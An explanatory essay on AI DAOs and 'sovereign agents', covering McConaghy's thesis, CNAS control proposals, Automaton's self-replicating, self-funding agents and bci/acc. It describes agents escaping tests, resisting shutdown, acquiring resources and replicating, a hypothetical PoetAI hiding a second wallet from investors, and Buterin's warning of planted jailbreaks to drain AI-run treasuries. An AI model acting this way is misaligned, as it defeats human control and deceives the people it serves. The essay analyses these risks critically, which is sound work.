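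That argument is strongest if a ban would do little to reduce the number of agents. If a ban deterred most of the people Ball has met, there would be fewer agents to become criminals. Ball answers that no rule can bind every AI developer in the world, and that only a few determined people would be needed to release an agent.

Ball proposes a system of permanent identities, like Social Security numbers, instead of a ban. An agent working for a person would be traceable to that person, and a sovereign agent would have its own identity. Businesses could then refuse to deal with an agent that had committed crimes, and its assets could be frozen. People could still speak anonymously online but could not rent large amounts of computing power anonymously. By default, sovereign agents would also be unable to buy houses or operate bulldozers.

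Freezing assets would be difficult for the reasons Marino and Juels give, so the system would depend mostly on companies that sell computing. It could help even if some of these companies ignored it, because an unregistered agent would have fewer suppliers and would probably pay higher prices. Ball thinks running costs are the limit that matters most. He admits that nobody is close to building such a system, and doubts that Americans would trust their government to run it.

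CNAS's *Sovereign Agents: The Pathway to Irreversible Loss of Control*, written by Ben Hayum with Janet Egan and Caleb Withers and published in autumn 2026, sets out a more conventional programme. The details that follow are second-hand, taken from the summary of its definitions and proposals in *Guilty On Two Counts* (Hermes, 2026), a blog post written by an AI agent.

The CNAS researchers call an agent persistent if it runs outside human control in pursuit of a fixed, limited goal, and sovereign if it pursues its own survival indefinitely. A minimally sovereign agent must be able to keep its model and computing running and change its own goals. The expanded form of sovereignty also requires the ability to acquire resources, build a distributed population, coordinate with other agents, resist shutdown and improve itself.

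This idea of sovereignty differs from McConaghy's. His art-selling program could run forever without changing its goal, so it would not meet even the minimal CNAS definition. An agent could also meet that definition without being able to resist shutdown, an ability his thesis requires. The headline of Euronews' *Beyond rogue AI, new 'sovereign agents' could evade every kill switch* (2026) therefore applies only to agents at the far end of the scale.

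The researchers argue for acting early because they see the escapes of summer 2026 as warning shots. They class the escaped agents as persistent, not sovereign, but write that "if sovereign agents are not already possible, they will be soon". It could be too late to start preparing once sovereign agents exist, since a population of agents on many computers would be much harder to remove than one agent in a laboratory.

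They want AI companies to test for sovereignty under their safety frameworks, and developers to build kill switches and test environments cut off from the internet. They also want lawmakers to require companies to report incidents, and Congress to make anyone who releases a sovereign agent liable for the harm it does. Liability gives companies with money and a reputation a strong reason to be careful. It would do less to deter someone who released an agent anonymously, and it can't recover an agent that has already spread.

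For that situation, CNAS proposes a public-private body modelled on the Conficker Working Group, which brought together technology companies and security researchers to fight the Conficker worm in 2009. The group largely cut the worm's operators off from the machines they had infected, but millions stayed infected for years. That was tolerable because Conficker could do little without instructions. A sovereign agent would not need instructions, so a similar group would have to find and stop its copies, or make it too expensive for them to keep running.

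## How the idea was received, and McConaghy's answer to the danger

CNAS treats an AI that nobody can stop as a threat to contain. Some of McConaghy's early readers were investors who were more interested in such an AI's money than in the danger it posed.

In *Disrupting Tech Monopolies & AI Tycoons* (2017), Lawrence Lundy expected AI agents on blockchains to accumulate tokens whether or not people managed them. He wrote for Outlier Ventures, an investment firm that backed companies building such agents, and he thanked McConaghy for driving the thinking on AI DAOs. Lundy reasoned that firms like Google and Facebook led in AI because they controlled the data. If people could sell their data through open exchanges, smaller developers could build good agents too, and a blockchain would let each agent collect payment. His examples were a self-driving car that pays for its own charging and an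 AI DAO that runs a neighbourhood's energy grid.

Lundy then asked, without answering, who would collect taxes from an AI DAO and what rate would not discourage it from working. Calculating the tax would be fairly easy. If a self-owning taxi took $40,000 in fares and spent $30,000, all on a public blockchain, anyone could see the $10,000 profit. Collecting it would be harder, because the tax office would have no legal person to bill and no key to the wallet. The office could instead tax the companies that charge and repair the taxi, which would probably raise their prices to cover it.

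### Whether a state could punish an AI

BitMEX's *Moai*, a 2023 essay published by the cryptocurrency exchange, reaches AI DAOs by a different route. It has five steps.

1. A state cannot kill or meaningfully punish an AI, so it cannot control one.
2. An AI therefore has no reason to follow the law.
3. People who deal with AIs will need agreements that enforce themselves, so AIs will organise as DAOs, using smart contracts on public blockchains.
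4. These DAOs will raise money and trade their tokens on decentralised exchanges, which are themselves smart contracts.
5. Traders prefer the busiest market, so a few of these exchanges will become global monopolies.

The practical conclusion is a tip to buy ether and the exchanges' tokens, from a writer who admits to favouring Ethereum.

The essay's example is PoetAI, a program that writes poems to order and needs money for training data. It creates a fixed number of tokens, keeps 80% and sells the rest. Its contract pays 75% of profits to token holders and reinvests 25%. On a profit of $1,000, outside investors would receive $150, and PoetAI would keep $850, including the payments on its own tokens. Changing the terms requires 95% of the votes, so PoetAI would need the support of three-quarters of the outside tokens. An AI might raise money this way before it earns any, which the art-selling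 program never had to do. BitMEX adds that PoetAI could not falsify its accounts, but it could sell poems through a second wallet that its investors didn't know about.

The argument depends on its first step, which assumes most of what it is supposed to prove. The essay describes a hypothetical AI that can copy or divide itself across many computers and countries, which would make it hard to shut down. But the agents that escaped from OpenAI's tests in summer 2026 did not copy themselves, and a PoetAI running on one rented server would be easy to stop.

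A state can also punish PoetAI without shutting it down. When PoetAI borrows money, it pledges some of its tokens, and the contract gives them to the lenders if PoetAI breaks the loan terms. This threat deters PoetAI only if it cares about losing tokens, in which case a fine would deter it too. The state's main difficulty is seizing the tokens, but it can still pressure the companies that sell PoetAI data and computing.

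### The modest version

People who build DAO software have mostly taken up a smaller part of the idea, AI as an aid to voting. In *QOC DAO* (2025), an AI scores each option against criteria the members agreed on and may suggest an outcome, but the members make the final decision. The design allows for more automation as trust in the AI grows. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, went further in February 2026 by proposing personal AI agents that learn from a member's past actions and vote for that member, according to *Vitalik Buterin proposes that AI votes for us*, a post promoting a rival voting system.

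Both proposals start close to McConaghy's gentlest route, in which busy token holders hand their votes to scripts. Unlike in an AI DAO, members can overrule the AI, but they may do so less as they come to trust it.

*Open Problems in DAOs* identifies the Endowment of Climate Intelligence as the first AI DAO to register legally. It was formed in March 2024 to govern ClimateGPT, a group of language models specialising in climate change. The organisation controls the AI and manages the revenue, which reverses McConaghy's arrangement, where the AI controls the organisation.

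Academic papers have tended to cite McConaghy for the benefits of combining AI with DAOs. Ly and Shojaei credit him with proposing the combination and mention that he explored its effects on society, but they go on to discuss uses such as managing a DAO's funds. Ballandies, Spychiger and colleagues (2026), in *DAO-enabled decentralized physical AI*, cite his 2016 work and three other sources for the view that AI improves coordination in decentralised organisations. They later discuss his problem of AIs that cannot be switched off, without citing him. They want people to be able to "pull the plug" on automated systems, and admit that nobody knows how to guarantee this in practice.

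### Objections from people who study DAOs

In *Slaying the Dragon*, Balietti, Saggese and colleagues (2025) worry that nobody may be able to explain an AI's decision or answer for it. They also expect people who trust their agents to stop supervising them. For example, a member might tell an agent in January to vote for risky investments, then lose a job in June and forget to change the instruction. The agent would still be following it in December.

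An agent with up-to-date instructions could still be tricked. In a September 2025 post, Buterin warned that if an AI allocates a project's funds, people will plant a jailbreak (a message designed to make an AI ignore its rules) plus "gimme all the money" in as many places as they can. ForkLog's *Vitalik Buterin warns against naive AI governance in crypto* reproduces the post.

This is especially a problem for the kind of AI DAO that McConaghy thought hardest to stop. The members of an ordinary DAO could replace an easily tricked AI after the first theft. But if nobody could change the contract, an attacker could repeat the trick until the money ran out. Many AI DAOs might therefore go broke before they became dangerous.

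Balietti and colleagues also doubt that most DAOs deserve the name. Turnout in DAO votes averages about 6.3% in one study they cite, compared with 70–80% in traditional corporations. In a sample of 342 DAOs, voters who each had more than 5% of the votes on a proposal together held 76.2% of the voting power. Even Ethereum depends on a small group, since ten people wrote 68% of the formal proposals to change it.

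Low turnout at individual votes may make the problem look worse than it is. Ballandies and colleagues point out that average turnout in Swiss referendums is about 45%, yet 80–90% of the population votes at least once in four years. DAO members might also take turns voting, but the researchers raise this only as a question for research.

The few people who control a DAO can probably stop an AI that works inside it, but an AI can have a wallet and money, and with enough money it could buy control. A large investor known as Humpy did something similar in 2024, accumulating tokens in Compound, a lending service, and using them to pass a proposal that sent part of Compound's reserves to a vault Humpy controlled.

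### Buterin and the self-funding agent

In February 2026 Sigil Wen, the founder of Conway Research, announced Automaton, an AI that "earns its existence, self-improves, and replicates without a human". Wu Shuo Blockchain's *Web4 Outlook* (2026) explains how it works. An agent creates an Ethereum wallet when it first starts, then wakes at intervals to look for ways to earn money. To buy computing, it sends a request, receives a price, signs a payment in stablecoins and gets the service. It cuts back when its balance is low and stops when the balance reaches zero. It can also edit its own code and start new agents with their own wallets and funds.

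Automaton therefore aims for the highest of Qu and colleagues' four levels of independence. Nancy (2026) reports in *Criticized by Vitalik Buterin for veering off course* that more than 18,000 agents registered within days. That figure measures interest in the software but doesn't show how many agents covered their costs. Speculators also pushed the value of an unofficial token above $11 million before its price fell sharply.

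Buterin replied, "Bro, this is wrong." According to CryptoRank's *‘This is wrong,’ Vitalik Buterin slams Web4 vision of superintelligent AI*, he objected mainly that the project lengthens the "feedback distance between humans and AIs". An agent that acts unchecked for weeks can go a long way wrong before a person corrects it. He thought this would produce worthless content today and, with more powerful AI, increase the risk of an irreversible disaster for humanity. He also objected to calling Automaton sovereign, because it runs on models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

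Automaton's dependence on OpenAI and Anthropic makes it less sovereign, but it also lets those companies cut it off. A version that ran its own model on decentralised computers would meet Buterin's second objection but make his first more serious. His position is consistent if he wants no such agents at all, and he had already written in January 2025 that AI done wrong creates independent, self-replicating life, while AI done right provides "mecha suits for the human mind".

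The press coverage quotes several defenders of Automaton but no reply from Wen. Wei Dai of the investment firm 1kx argued that telling people what not to build is futile, and that shaping the platforms sovereign agents will run on is better. Nader Dabit, formerly of the blockchain company Eigen Labs, said the industry needed more such experiments, even ones that fail. His argument works well for an experiment that ends when it fails, but is weaker for software designed to copy itself, because a failed design could leave copies running.

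### The remedies McConaghy rejects

McConaghy's answer to the danger, which he calls bci/acc, is closer to Buterin's "mecha suits" than to Automaton. BCI stands for brain-computer interface, a device that lets a person control a computer by thought and may also send signals back to the brain. The "acc" comes from effective accelerationism, a movement that wants technology to advance faster. In his slides, from around the start of 2024, McConaghy first dismisses the alternatives.

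| Proposal | McConaghy's objection |
|---|---|
| Let go, because this is evolution | Humanity wants a role in the future |
| Cage the AI and unplug it if it causes problems | A smart AI will already be decentralised |
| Build a fancier cage | Humans are gullible |
| Slow AI down, then solve the problem | There are no actual brakes |
| Speed AI up and let everyone have it | AI would still overtake people |
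| Get an AGI to solve it | A clown emoji |
| Align a finished AI with an added layer | Endless jailbreaks |

He expands on some of these in an early 2024 interview, roughly transcribed in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 222*. He argues that a slowdown would fail if even one country or company didn't comply, and that the United States and China both have too much at stake to stop. He compares a slowdown to nuclear disarmament, which has not got rid of nuclear weapons. But arsenals are much smaller than they were in the 1980s, so an imperfect agreement can still achieve something. He also objects that a delay doesn't solve the underlying problem. Rutt replies that people who ask for a delay want time to look for a solution.

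McConaghy should arguably be one of those people. His plan depends on human intelligence catching up with AI, and any delay to AI would give people more time.

He is more sympathetic to making AI widely available, because thousands of AIs might keep each other in check, much as the branches of the American government do. However, a balance of power among AIs would not necessarily leave any power to humans. He also takes seriously the idea of aligning an AI as it grows, but asks how people could align something a thousand times smarter than themselves. He proposes starting with a machine no smarter than they are and attaching it to a brain.

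### From smart glasses to minds on a blockchain

McConaghy would begin with wearable devices for healthy people, whereas Neuralink began with implants for people with medical conditions. The devices include glasses that display subtitles, headsets that track the eyes and sensors that pick up electrical signals from the scalp. He hopes to make them popular through silent messaging, in which a person composes a text by thought or eye movement and the recipient reads it on glasses. Other uses include private questions to a language model, a searchable record of everything the wearer has seen, and conversations in pictures.

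Popularity matters because wearable devices carry little information per second between the brain and the computer. McConaghy expects users to want more, and some to accept optogenetics, which uses light to control genetically modified nerve cells, or brain implants to get it. He complains that regulators focus on whether a device is safe for a particular patient and give little weight to AI's risk to humanity. If Western governments refuse permission, he expects smaller countries to go first.

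The implant would connect the brain to a silicon "co-brain". In the interview, McConaghy suggests keeping the co-brain weak at first, so that the brain can train it through constant feedback. Companies already train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and here the ratings would come from one person's brain. As bandwidth increased, the co-brain would match the brain's power and then far exceed it. He hopes it would still feel like part of the same person. When the body died, the silicon part would carry on.

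McConaghy wants this final mind to be "all on-chain" so that no company controls it. A company that ran someone's co-brain could read their thoughts, and one that ran their whole mind could switch them off. Bitcoin users say that without the keys, the coins aren't really yours, and he adapts this to "Not your keys, not your thoughts". In effect, he wants to turn people into something like AI DAOs, so that a human mind would have the same protection against shutdown that makes an AI dangerous.

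A person whose mind ran on a blockchain would share the AI DAO's weaknesses. They would stop running if they could no longer pay for computing, and their thoughts would need privacy protection that blockchains do not provide. McConaghy accepts that this problem is unsolved. A stolen private key could also be worse than a stolen wallet if it gave the thief control of the person's mind.

Rutt also warns that a hostile AI could use the implant to manipulate people directly. McConaghy replies that the brain's link to its co-brain would have much higher bandwidth than the co-brain's link to the outside world, and that being hacked by part of yourself makes little sense. He concedes that the co-brain might only pretend to be part of you. His bandwidth argument is also weak, since an attacker may need to send very little data to take over a computer.

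### Whether people could keep up

Even if every step worked, bci/acc would give some people a chance to compete with a sovereign AI but would not let anyone switch it off. That fits McConaghy's long-standing goal of keeping a role for humanity, though it offers little to people who cannot afford an implant or do not want one.

In early 2024 McConaghy expected superintelligence in three to ten years, between 2027 and 2034. Rutt thought it would probably take longer. Nearly three of those years have passed. McConaghy's steps have to happen largely in order, because he relies on popular wearables to create demand for implants and on that demand to move regulators. If it took three years to make wearables popular, three more to get implants approved for healthy people and another four to implant them in millions of people, the co-brains would only begin to grow in 2034, at the end of his range.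 He thinks uploading a mind directly is too far off to help.

On The Jim Rutt Show, Rutt also raises a harder version of the timing problem. He suspects that independent AIs would pull ahead of AIs tied to human brains, because the latter have to keep in step with those brains. He offers some hope from chess, where by his account teams of humans and computers could beat the best computers for about 18 years after Deep Blue defeated the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. But computers eventually won without help, and Rutt warns that the equivalent period for superintelligence might be less than two years. McConaghy likes the comparison. In his experience of chip design, engineers knew about practical constraints that the software missed, and their control of the money also gave them influence.

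He hopes that people with co-brains will have a similar advantage, because humans control nearly all the world's resources and new AIs will start with few. He expects AIs to acquire more over time and admits that whether people can stay competitive is an open question. If AIs can earn and keep their own money, as his 2016 thesis argues, the human advantage in resources will shrink while people wait for implants, making it harder for them to compete.
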